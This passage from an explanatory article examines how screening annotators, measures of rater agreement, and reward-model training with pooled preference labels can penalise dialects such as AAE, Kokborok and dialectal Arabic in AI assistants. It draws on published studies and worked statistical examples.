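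The loss is greater if the developer gives each reply to three randomly chosen raters and takes the majority view. The table's last column gives the chance that at least two of the three mainly use the dialect. The bottom row shows the figures after a second test with the same pass rates.

| Stage | Mainly use the dialect | Others | Dialect group's share | Chance of a majority on a panel of three |
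|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 700 | 30% | 21.6% |
| After the grammar test | 120 | 560 | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| After a second test | 48 | 448 | 9.7% | 2.6% |

The bottom row assumes that people who pass the first test are no more likely than others to pass the second. In practice they often would be, so the second test would remove fewer people. The real pass rates could also be closer together or further apart than 40% and 80%. To measure them, a developer would have to ask applicants which variety they mainly use before testing them, then count how many in each group passed.

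Other language tests assess the variety itself. Whitehouse and colleagues relied on their contractor's fluency certificates for most annotators, but required the experts they hired directly to complete a 30-minute interview with a specialist in the language. A certificate's value depends on agreement about what it should test, which is easy to find for Danish but hard to find for Sa'idi. An interview can be more flexible, but a fluent dialect speaker may use very little dialect with a stranger.

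Zhou and colleagues had applicants name their dialect and then take a quiz that assigned them to one dialect or none. Only applicants whose quiz result matched the dialect they had named could continue. This catches people who claim a dialect they don't know, and it lets people without a degree prove that they know theirs.

The quiz could also reject real speakers. Black respondents in the 1984 survey often rejected the use of "ain't" to mean "didn't", so a quiz built on that form might have turned away many AAE speakers. Allowing only one dialect per person is also awkward for someone who grew up with both AAE and Chicano English, the English of many Mexican Americans. Nobody can write a quiz about a dialect that hasn't been described, so the method is least available where developers have the fewest other ways to check raters.

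### Matching the developer's answers

After checking what applicants know, developers often check whether applicants agree with the people hiring them. Ouyang and colleagues compared applicants' labels for sensitive text and rankings of replies with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. *Llama 2* describes a similar step in which applicants graded and ranked replies, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions.

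These tests screen out people who are careless or have misread the instructions. They also screen out careful people with different views, and a score of 20 out of 31 doesn't show which group an applicant belongs to. If the researchers all write standard English and think that an assistant should too, an applicant who prefers replies with some dialect will lose marks whenever a test item involves that choice.

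Whitehouse and colleagues required annotators to reach 80% agreement with labels the researchers had written themselves. Those who fell short received more training rather than being rejected outright. This is kinder and keeps more annotators, but it still teaches them to answer as the researchers would.

The grading guide measures fluency against an "expert-level native speaker" and gives higher marks to replies with varied sentences and bullet points. At the bottom of the scale it lists "improper regional variants", with "lift" and "elevator" as the example. A rater who comes from a place where people say both words, or who finds bullet points unnatural, would have to learn to grade against her own sense of what sounds right.

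In a pilot covering five languages they speak themselves, the researchers also could not reliably agree on whether replies had the right local tone. Annotators agreed more after the researchers rewrote the prompts and guidelines. This may be because the questions became clearer, or because the new guidelines specified what to prefer.

Küpers plans a smaller check, in which each session includes five to ten translations already known to be good or bad. He can then filter out raters whose scores are too far from the expected values. Any attentive speaker should notice a bad translation that means the opposite of the English. But if a translation is labeled bad for its spelling or for using a word from the next district, the check could exclude a rater who is right about her own speech.

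Elsewhere, Küpers allows for this kind of variation. Two translators will independently translate the same 30 sentences into each dialect, and he will publish both versions without calling either correct. The calibration items would be fairer if they used only translations that both translators judged the same way.

### Disagreement after hiring

Screening continues after the work starts. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests safety filters in African languages, recruited three native speakers per language through an African AI community, preferring people with a background in linguistics, annotation or translation. These annotators labelled texts as safe or unsafe. Where agreement was low, the project told them and asked them to review their labels, without saying which were disputed. Agreement on the safe-or-unsafe task then rose to nearly perfect.

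No annotators had to leave, and keeping the disputed items secret made it harder for them to copy one another. Some no doubt found real mistakes in their own labels, but others may have replaced an unusual judgment with the one they expected their colleagues to give. If a project keeps only the revised labels, researchers cannot tell how often each happened.

Another approach is to give one person's rating more weight. Whitehouse and colleagues had an expert annotator for 43 of the languages in their study and compared the contractor's raters with that expert to find errors. When they later tested how well AI models could judge replies, they treated the expert's rating as correct wherever they had one, even if the three or more other people who had rated the same reply disagreed.

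Küpers chose volunteers over a small academic panel because he wanted judges from the community that uses the assistant. But when their ratings of a sentence differ by two points or more on a five-point scale, he plans to have an academic from outside the project decide.

Zhou and colleagues removed prompts rather than people. Two speakers checked each pair of prompts, and they kept a pair only if both speakers approved it, which removed 35.9% of the prompts. This is a good way to get sentences that hardly anyone will object to, but it also discards words that only some speakers know, and dialects have many such words.

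### What developers disclose

*Llama 2* and *MENLO* give unusually detailed accounts of how Meta screened raters. *Llama 2* describes a grammar test in English, and *MENLO* improves on it with separate checks in each language. But *MENLO* is a research dataset, and it does not show how Meta selects the people whose preferences train its products. The work of Oh and colleagues, most of whom are at Amazon, does not show this for Amazon either.

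Academic papers are easier to survey. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model matched the final labels about as closely as two people matched each other.

| Detail | Tasks for which the paper reports it |
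|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, released with the paper | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

A reader can usually learn that a project hired crowdworkers or students, but seldom how well they knew the language. Papers on multilingual or linguistic tasks reported proficiency somewhat more often than others. The omission may be minor in a study of standard English, but it is serious in a study of dialect, where the results depend on how well the raters know the dialect.

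Throughout the period, studies in which people evaluate a model's output gave less detail than studies that build a dataset. They more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions about annotators, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting was already improving before the checklist and has improved more slowly since.

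The true rates may be lower than these, because the team selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation. The human coders also disagreed more about recruitment and expertise, which papers seem to report most, than about plain facts such as pay. The audit did not record the language of each task, so it does not allow a comparison between Kokborok and English. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also point out that researchers may have trained annotators without mentioning it in their paper.

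Protecting raters' privacy is a good reason to publish less about them when they come from a small community. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, described its nine annotators only as country teams because individual details could have made them identifiable. If a dialect has only a few thousand speakers, a rater's age, village and schooling might be enough for a neighbour to identify her.

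## What agreement between raters shows

Agreement between raters shows only that they judged alike, not whether they were right or why they agreed. Still, AI companies screen raters by how often their answers match the company's own, and researchers report agreement between raters as evidence that their labels are good. For a variety with no published grammar or dictionary, agreement may be the only evidence they have.

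### Cohen's kappa

Two people who guess will agree some of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. For two raters, the most common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters mark 100 sentences as natural or unnatural. Both mark 60 as natural and 20 as unnatural. They disagree on the other 20, and each rater calls ten of those natural. They agree on 80% of the sentences. Each has called 70% of the sentences natural, so by chance they would both say "natural" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "unnatural" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for a total chance agreement of 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

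Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. If each rater calls 95 of 100 sentences natural and they agree on 90, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is −0.05. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) uses almost the same figures to argue that good labels do not require high kappa. A team testing a model that writes a dialect well could easily get this result, because most of the sentences would be natural.

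The basic form of kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Statistics that give credit for near misses can give much higher scores for the same ratings. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) analysed about 124,000 Arabic newspaper comments, each rated by three people on a four-step scale from standard to mostly dialectal. Agreement was 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, and 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, set to penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

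### When raters agree on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who make the same mistake will agree, and that raters who share a bias make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose speakers of a dialect would naturally say all 100 sentences in a set, but 50 of the sentences contain a form that teachers condemn. Two raters who apply the school rule accept the same 50 sentences and reject the same 50. Their kappa is 1, the maximum, although half their answers are wrong. A third rater correctly accepts all 100. Her kappa with each of the others is 0, because a rater who always gives the same answer agrees with others no more often than chance predicts. A developer who dropped the rater with the lowest agreement would lose the only accurate one.

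Shared training can also raise agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) compared groups of people who had rated arguments. It found that the groups differed systematically and that experts agreed with one another most, though still not very well. The experts may agree because they see more in an argument than other people do, or because they learned the same criteria.

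In a study of Nepali, higher agreement came with lower accuracy. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, asked three native speakers to label 300 YouTube comments about migration by the attitude each expressed, such as anger at the state or duty to family. The speakers' average kappa was 0.55, while three language models that labelled the same comments agreed with one another more, at 0.72.

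However, the models had to choose an attitude for every comment, and the speakers judged that 116 of the 300 expressed none. The models scored only about 0.5 out of 1 against the speakers' labels. When Nyachhyon and colleagues let the models answer that a comment expressed no attitude, agreement between the models fell to 0.65, but their scores rose to between 0.67 and 0.75. A team that checked only agreement would therefore have chosen the worse labels.

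*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that high agreement scores require removing divergent raters or labels. That is too strong, since a clearer question can also raise agreement. But removing raters is quicker than rewriting a task, and a published kappa score does not show which a project did.

### When good judges disagree

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Scots from different regions, for instance, can disagree about "div" and each be right about their own community.

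People from one community can disagree too. The Nepali speakers agreed fairly well on whether a comment expressed an attitude (0.64), but less well on which one (0.42). Nyachhyon and colleagues attribute this to real differences in interpretation, since the same comment can sound angry to one reader and despairing to another. That is plausible, but unclear categories could also explain it. Asking the speakers to label the comments again a month later would help distinguish the two explanations, because people who interpret the comments differently should repeat their own answers, while people who are unsure should change some of them.

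### The Kokborok ratings

Nyalang and Debbarma's evaluation of machine translation into Kokborok shows how much can depend on the interpretation of a kappa. Their three annotators were an expert on the language's structure, a native researcher who specialises in Kokborok linguistics, and an untrained native speaker. Each scored the same 50 everyday sentences without seeing the others' scores.

| Pair of raters | Kappa for meaning | Kappa for naturalness |
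|---|---|---|
| Expert and researcher | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Expert and untrained speaker | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Researcher and untrained speaker | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Nyalang and Debbarma call the agreement between the two trained raters "substantial" and say it gives confidence that the human assessment is reliable. They attribute the untrained speaker's low agreement to how non-experts interpret rating scales. The label "substantial" comes from cut-offs that two statisticians proposed in 1977 from personal opinion.

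The kappa of 0.67 also covers only two of the three raters. The paper's average scores, 3.74 out of 5 for meaning and 3.70 for naturalness, include the untrained speaker's ratings. Agreement between the other two raters cannot show that those ratings are reliable.

The small number of sentences does not explain the gap. If chance agreement was around 30%, a rough 95% interval would be 0.50 to 0.84 for the trained pair, and −0.06 to 0.33 for the expert and the untrained speaker. The number of raters is a much bigger problem, because with only one of each kind, the difference could come from training or from the person.

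Several explanations fit these figures, and each predicts something that further data could show.

| Explanation | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| The untrained speaker rated carelessly or found the task confusing | The speaker's scores change when they rate the same sentences again |
| The speaker held similar views but used the scale differently | The speaker ranks the sentences in much the same order as the others |
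| The trained raters share a written or academic norm | Other untrained speakers agree with this one, and trained ones with the trained pair |
| The raters speak different dialects | People agree with others from their own dialect, whether or not they have training |

The second explanation is the easiest to check, because checking it requires only the existing scores. A rater who always scored one point lower than a colleague would rank the sentences in the same order and could still have a negative kappa. The untrained speaker did not score consistently one point lower, since their averages (3.64 and 3.54) were at most about a quarter of a point below the others'. But the speaker may have used 1 and 5 freely while the trained raters stayed near the middle.

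Weak English among the raters could also explain the low agreement on meaning, because they had to compare each translation with an English sentence. It should have mattered less for naturalness, which a speaker can judge from the Kokborok alone, but agreement on naturalness was just as low.

Dialect could plausibly explain why the raters disagreed. Nyalang and Debbarma note that Kokborok has nine dialects, named after tribal communities such as the Reang and the Jamatia, but do not say which ones the raters speak. To separate the effects of dialect and training, a project would need at least two trained and two untrained speakers from each of two dialects. It could also ask each rater to rewrite the sentences they marked down, and compare the corrections with recorded speech.

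Until someone collects such data, the 0.67 agreement shows only that two specialists scored 50 sentences similarly. It is not a reason to trust them over the untrained speaker on what sounds natural.

### Agreement on dialectal Arabic

Arabic provides much more data. People write in Modern Standard Arabic, in regional dialects or in a mixture, and speakers of different dialects do not always understand one another. Many projects still assign texts to Arabic speakers at random. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) tested how this affects agreement in 15 public datasets.

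One study used a model trained on newspaper comments to score how far each sentence departs from the standard variety, from 0 to 1. It divided the sentences into ten bands by score and calculated, for each band, how often all the annotators of a sentence chose the same label. Twelve of the datasets were labelled for something other than dialect, such as sarcasm, offensive language or sentiment. In eight of these, agreement fell as the text became more dialectal.

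In the other three datasets, annotators had to name the dialect, and they agreed more often on strongly dialectal text. A sentence full of Egyptian words is easy to recognise as Egyptian, even for someone who cannot follow all of it. Where "standard" was one of the options, annotators also agreed well on sentences with almost no dialect, and had the most trouble with sentences in between.

The decline in the other tasks was most consistent for sentences that the majority labelled neutral, inoffensive or not sarcastic. A reader has to understand all of a comment to be sure it contains no insult, but one familiar word can be enough to conclude that it does. For example, three annotators all applied the hate speech label to a heavily dialectal comment containing the standard Arabic for "you insect". Keleg and colleagues warn that annotators who rely on such cues may agree on the wrong label.

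Earlier researchers had recommended sending every text to speakers of its dialect. That is difficult because software often misidentifies dialects and some countries have few annotators on the platforms. Keleg and colleagues suggest scoring each text for dialectness first. Speakers of any dialect can label low-scoring texts, but native speakers of the matching dialect should have priority for high-scoring ones. Software also identifies the dialect of high-scoring texts more accurately. In six of the 15 datasets, more than half the sentences scored below 0.1, so this would save a lot of effort.

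The advice is sensible, though the study does not prove that mismatched dialects caused the disagreement. Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects the annotators spoke, and dialectal comments may be harder to classify for other reasons, for example because they are more personal. The approach would also be hard to use for Kokborok, which has no comparable collection of rated text.

### Inferring who is competent

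Some statistical methods use agreement between raters to estimate how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patients' medical records, where doctors' notes can conflict and nobody knows the true answer.

Their model gives each rater a set of error rates, such as how often they call an unnatural sentence natural. The calculation can start from a provisional answer key, for instance the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates from the key, uses those rates to revise the key, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

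The final answer can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories, which could be "natural" and "unnatural". Suppose 20% of sentences are natural, and two raters call a sentence natural while a third calls it unnatural. The first two raters accept 75% and 65% of natural sentences, but also 40% and 30% of unnatural ones. The third wrongly rejects 10% of natural sentences and correctly rejects 80% of unnatural ones. Given these rates, the sentence is probably unnatural.

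- Natural: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Unnatural: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The second figure is 89% of the total, so the sentence is probably unnatural despite the vote.

The model assumes that every item has one correct label, that raters make their mistakes independently, and that a rater's error rates are the same for all items with the same true label. It also fails if too many raters are usually wrong. Dialect work can easily break these assumptions. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item where the method does worse than a simple majority vote because the method gives most weight to people who are expert in only one type. Panel members who are excellent on standard sentences and poor on dialect ones would be experts of this kind.

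Anthropologists developed a similar method, cultural consensus theory, for fieldwork in which the researcher knows neither the answers nor which informants to trust. One of its inspirations was James Boster's study of the Aguaruna, in which he led people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, so he inferred that they knew more.

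In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) expressed this idea mathematically. They define a person's competence, D, as the probability of knowing the answer to a question, and assume that people who don't know it guess. On yes-or-no questions, two people should then give the same answer in (1 + D₁D₂) / 2 of cases. Suppose A and B match on 78% of questions, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 71%. The only competences that fit are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. The researcher can then weight each person's answers by competence to infer the answer key.

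The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally competent on every question. When Romney and colleagues tested it on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions, the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question but one. It gave the name of the star of *Spartacus* as Burton because most students wrongly believed that.

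The method includes a check on whether everyone shares one answer key. If they do, a single factor should account for most of the pattern of agreement, and everyone should have a positive value on it. In Guatemala, the first factor explained 69% of the variation in people's views on which diseases are contagious, and the second only 8%. For their views on which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and about half the people had negative values on the first factor. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

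This check can reveal a split among raters, but not a mistake they all share. Raters who all learned the same school rule will pass easily. Romney and colleagues themselves warn that the method works poorly with people who "know" wrong answers. It recovers a community's shared belief, which may be what a developer needs when asking how an assistant ought to write, but that belief can be wrong about what people say.

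The word "competence" is therefore easy to misread. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the method to people and language models answering the World Values Survey. The models scored higher than the people on some topics, but Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high score means a respondent's answers are close to the majority's, not that the respondent knows the culture better.

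### How a majority can hide a dialect

A speaker who judges correctly can disagree with every other rater. In a small example, four raters from elsewhere in Scotland and one from the North East judge ten sentences for use in a North East assistant. Six contain nothing local, and all five raters judge them correctly, accepting four and rejecting two. The other four contain "div" and are natural in the North East, but only the local rater accepts them.

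| | Outsiders (four raters) | Local rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for the North East | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement with the majority | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Competence by cultural consensus theory | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The outsiders match one another every time, so each gets a competence of 1. The local rater matches them on 60% of sentences, which gives her 0.2. These values fit the data exactly, so the data pass the check for a single answer key. Starting from the majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that she accepts two-thirds of unnatural sentences. A developer would probably remove her, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn to penalize "div".

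Adding a second person from the North East would change this. The two local raters would match on all ten sentences, whereas two people with a competence of 0.2 should match on only about half. The first factor would then be only about twice the size of the second, a sign that the panel may contain two groups and that the local raters' answers may reflect a dialect rather than poor rating.

### Separate labels for each group

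The alternative is to keep a separate answer for each group, so that "I div like a scone!" can be natural in the North East and unnatural in Glasgow. *NUTMEG* (2025) does this by estimating a true label for each group as well as each rater's competence. In simulations, it recovered both groups' labels even when the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values and were about as accurate for minority raters as for the rest. Methods that ignore groups can lead a researcher to mistake competent minority raters for incompetent ones.

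Developers do not always need to know the groups beforehand. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory that allows several answer keys in one sample. But this method can find a group only if enough of its members took part.

Separate labels for each dialect require many more raters. Romney and colleagues calculated that a researcher needs nine people to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence if their average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. If each of the nine Kokborok dialects needed its own labels, the Kokborok evaluation, which had three raters, would have needed 81 in the first case and 207 in the second.

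Small groups are also more vulnerable to careless raters. In the simulations for *NUTMEG*, accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%. Some items had too few minority raters for anyone to tell a real difference from random answers.

A project can reduce the work by collecting separate labels only where it has reason to expect a difference. Speakers of any dialect could judge sentences with no local features, as in the advice on Arabic, leaving more raters for the disputed forms. In the example above, only the four sentences with "div" needed a local panel.

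Dividing raters into smaller groups will not explain all of their disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested every possible way of grouping annotators and found some disagreement that no grouping could account for. Two sisters from the same village may differ over a sentence. Projects should therefore keep each person's ratings as well as the group's label. Nyachhyon and colleagues published all three speakers' individual labels, so other researchers can study disagreements that a majority vote would have erased.

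## How raters' preferences become a reward model's bias

Developers usually train a reward model on all the raters' labels together, without identifying who gave each label. If most raters mark down replies in dialect, for whatever reason, the model learns to score those replies lower. The next stage of training can then make the language model avoid dialect almost entirely, even if only a moderate majority of raters marked it down.

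### From votes to scores

The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then:

chance that a rater prefers A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The predicted chance that a rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels as well as possible. If raters choose A with frequency p, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

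Suppose 10% of raters speak a dialect and choose a dialect reply over an equally good standard one with probability 0.8, while the other 90% choose it with probability 0.2. The dialect reply then wins 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of the time, so its score is 1.05 below the standard reply's, since ln(0.26/0.74) = −1.05. If only dialect speakers had rated the replies, its score would be 1.39 above the standard reply's, since ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

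The 0.8 is an assumption, so hiring speakers does not guarantee a positive gap. The native speakers who compared assistant replies for Oh and colleagues mostly preferred the restrained version. If ties are excluded, a reward model trained on their labels would score the fuller dialect reply about 2.9 points below the restrained one. Pooling speakers' labels with those of other raters is a problem when the two groups prefer different replies.

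### How training amplifies the gap

When developers use these scores to train the language model, they also penalize it for moving too far from its starting point, because a model that chases the score alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score highly. The quantity they maximize is:

average score − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving them.

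At the best trade-off between score and penalty, shifting a little probability from reply B to reply A brings no further gain. Per unit of probability shifted, the average score rises by the gap between the two replies' scores, and the penalty rises by β times the change in the log odds of A against B since training began. These amounts are equal when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β).

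A gap of −1.05 multiplies the odds of the dialect reply by 0.12 if β is 0.5, and by 0.00003 if β is 0.1. The table shows the effect on a model that initially writes the two replies equally often. The 30% and 17.6% rows use the shares of dialect speakers before and after the grammar test in the earlier recruitment example.

| Speakers' share of raters | Raters' choices for the dialect reply | Score gap | Model writes dialect, β = 0.5 | Model writes dialect, β = 0.1 |
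|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | −1.05 | 11% | 0.003% |
| 17.6% | 31% | −0.82 | 16% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 38% | −0.49 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 | 94% | 99.9999% |

The model would write dialect as often as the raters chose it only when β is 1. At lower values, it writes the majority's choice more often than the raters chose it, even when speakers are the majority. In the bottom row, speakers chose the standard reply a fifth of the time, yet at β = 0.1 the model almost never writes it. A more representative panel changes which reply the model favors, but it does not preserve the variety in people's preferences.

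These figures describe the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier. Real replies also differ in more than dialect, so a clearly more useful dialect reply could make up the 1.05 points. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO is based on the same two formulas, so pooling has the same effect.

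### Hidden differences between raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. The dialect a rater speaks is usually hidden context. The paper proves that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any score to any reply, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

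A Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two replies, but with three, the reply that most raters rank first can lose. Suppose 55 of 100 raters speak a dialect and rank a reply in real dialect first, a standard reply second, and a caricature of the dialect third. The other 45 rank the standard reply first and cannot tell the real dialect from the caricature, so they rank those two at random.

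Raters prefer the real dialect to the standard reply 55% of the time and to the caricature 77.5% of the time, an average of 66%. They prefer the standard reply to the real dialect only 45% of the time, but they always prefer it to the caricature, so its average is 72.5%. The reward model therefore gives the standard reply the highest score, although most raters prefer the real dialect to it. The real dialect loses votes to the caricature because the outsiders can't recognize a bad imitation, as Maher's results on fake AAE would suggest.

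The speakers could reverse the result by pretending to prefer the caricature to the standard reply, which would cut the standard reply's average to 45%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. A campaigner for a dialect might do so knowingly, but would have to know what other replies the developer was comparing.

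A Borda count also does not account for how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score this information low, although it only slightly inconveniences those users and is very important to the rest. Similarly, most raters might slightly prefer a reply in the standard variety, while the few who mainly use the dialect find it hard to follow.

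### When the prompt helps

Developers can reduce the problem by giving the reward model information that reveals the hidden context. The user's prompt is an obvious candidate because reward models already read it. If speakers rated the replies to dialect prompts and other people rated the replies to standard prompts, a reward model could learn a gap of +1.39 for dialect prompts and −1.39 for standard ones.

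This works only if the developer matches raters to prompts. When the same mixed pool rates everything regardless of the prompt's dialect, the gap is −1.05 for both dialect and standard prompts. The model also can't identify dialect speakers from their prompts if they switch to the standard when they type to a chatbot. And the training data must contain enough dialect prompts for the model to learn that they call for different responses.

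### Tests of reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on AAE. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply, and removed the items that contained code, leaving 1,843. They then used fixed rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAE, and counted how often each reward model scored the better reply higher.

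All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE version, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A reward model can be less accurate at judging content written in AAE without having any general preference for standard English.

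Mire and colleagues tested for such a preference by comparing how reward models scored the standard and AAE versions of each reply. All 17 models scored the standard versions higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But the AAE versions were rule-based translations. Three AAE speakers had checked the ten grammar rules sentence by sentence and judged each to be at least 91% accurate. Ten further rules changed spellings to suggest pronunciation, and AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the resulting text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated reply told the user to "uploat" some test results, which either a reward model or an AAE speaker could mark down as a spelling mistake.

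The team repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs, each matching AAE that people had written or spoken, mostly on Twitter, with a human translation into standard English. This time 11 of the 17 models scored the AAE higher, nine of them significantly. The differences were mostly small.

Both data sets paired original texts with translations. The originals were the standard versions in the first set and the AAE versions in the second. These models may therefore be partly rewarding text for being original rather than translated. This would explain why the direction changed, though not why six models still scored the standard translations higher. The second test was also less like how developers use reward models, since tweets are not replies and Mire and colleagues had to leave the prompt empty. When they instead scored how AAE-like each text was, nine models gave lower scores to the more AAE-like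 texts, but those texts also differed in topic.

In the rule-translated data, the dialect of the prompt had little effect on the reward models' preference for standard replies. All 17 models scored the standard reply above the AAE one, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations when the prompt was in AAE and by 0.39 to 0.96 when it was standard. The models might have responded more to natural AAE.

### When preferences change with the topic

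Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no consistent penalty for AAE. She gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and in AAE, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the answer significantly differently depending on the dialect of the problem, but the direction varied by task. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems (by 0.43 on average) and higher for AAE on logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). Scores on mathematics problems did not differ significantly. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

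The differences may not affect what a language model writes. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. It could add five points to every reply to an AAE prompt and still predict every label equally well. Those five points would also cancel out when the developer trained the language model. Mire and colleagues made the comparison that matters for training, between two replies to the same prompt.

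In a second test, Yang asked "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored single words and word fragments as answers. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This suggests that reward models do not simply penalize dialect words. The test provides little evidence about whole replies, because the two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question.

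### What preference training changes

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues examined the language models themselves. They compared three released versions of each of ten open models: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version trained to imitate example replies; and a version further trained on preference pairs with DPO. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English, then rewrote each in other varieties, including AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), and British and Australian spelling.

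Nearly all the replies moved towards the American standard. When the base version of OLMo-2-7B continued a user's text, it reproduced about 14% of the difference between British and American spelling, 5% of the difference for Singlish and 2% for AAE. After DPO, the figures were 6%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The model could still write AAE when asked, using AAE features at 57% of the rate in real AAE texts, compared with under 1% by default.

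A model that answers almost everyone in standard English may still have learned to favour some users' varieties. To test this, Kou and colleagues paired a standard reply with a version that differed only in features of the user's variety, such as "your sister, who keep dragging you" instead of "who keeps dragging you". They measured how far the DPO step had raised or lowered the probability of the version in the user's variety relative to the standard one, then subtracted the same change for a user who had written in standard American English.

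On this measure, DPO made models less inclined to match AAE in nine of the ten lineages, while in nine it did not detectably discourage matching British and Australian spelling. After adjusting for the length of each version and how likely it was beforehand, the two spelling varieties had an advantage over AAE and Singlish in all ten lineages. The advantage averaged 0.020 natural-log units per token (a word or part of one), or about 2%. Over a 100-token reply, that would multiply the odds roughly sevenfold.

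The ten-out-of-ten result is less secure than it looks. Kou and colleagues added this test after registering their plan. In their registered analysis, the effect went in the same direction in nine lineages but was statistically clear in only two. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite pattern. The test also compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, and "colour" for "color" is a much smaller change than a missing verb ending. Either prestige or the type of feature could therefore explain the result.

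### What part did the raters play?

The preference data for these lineages contain very little dialect, so raters had few chances to vote against it. Kou and colleagues' software flagged only 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B as containing AAE or Singlish, and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3. Even these figures are too high, because at most two of the eight flagged examples the researchers checked were really dialect. When a prompt did seem to contain AAE, the chosen and rejected replies contained almost the same amount of it, and exactly the same amount in 87% of cases.

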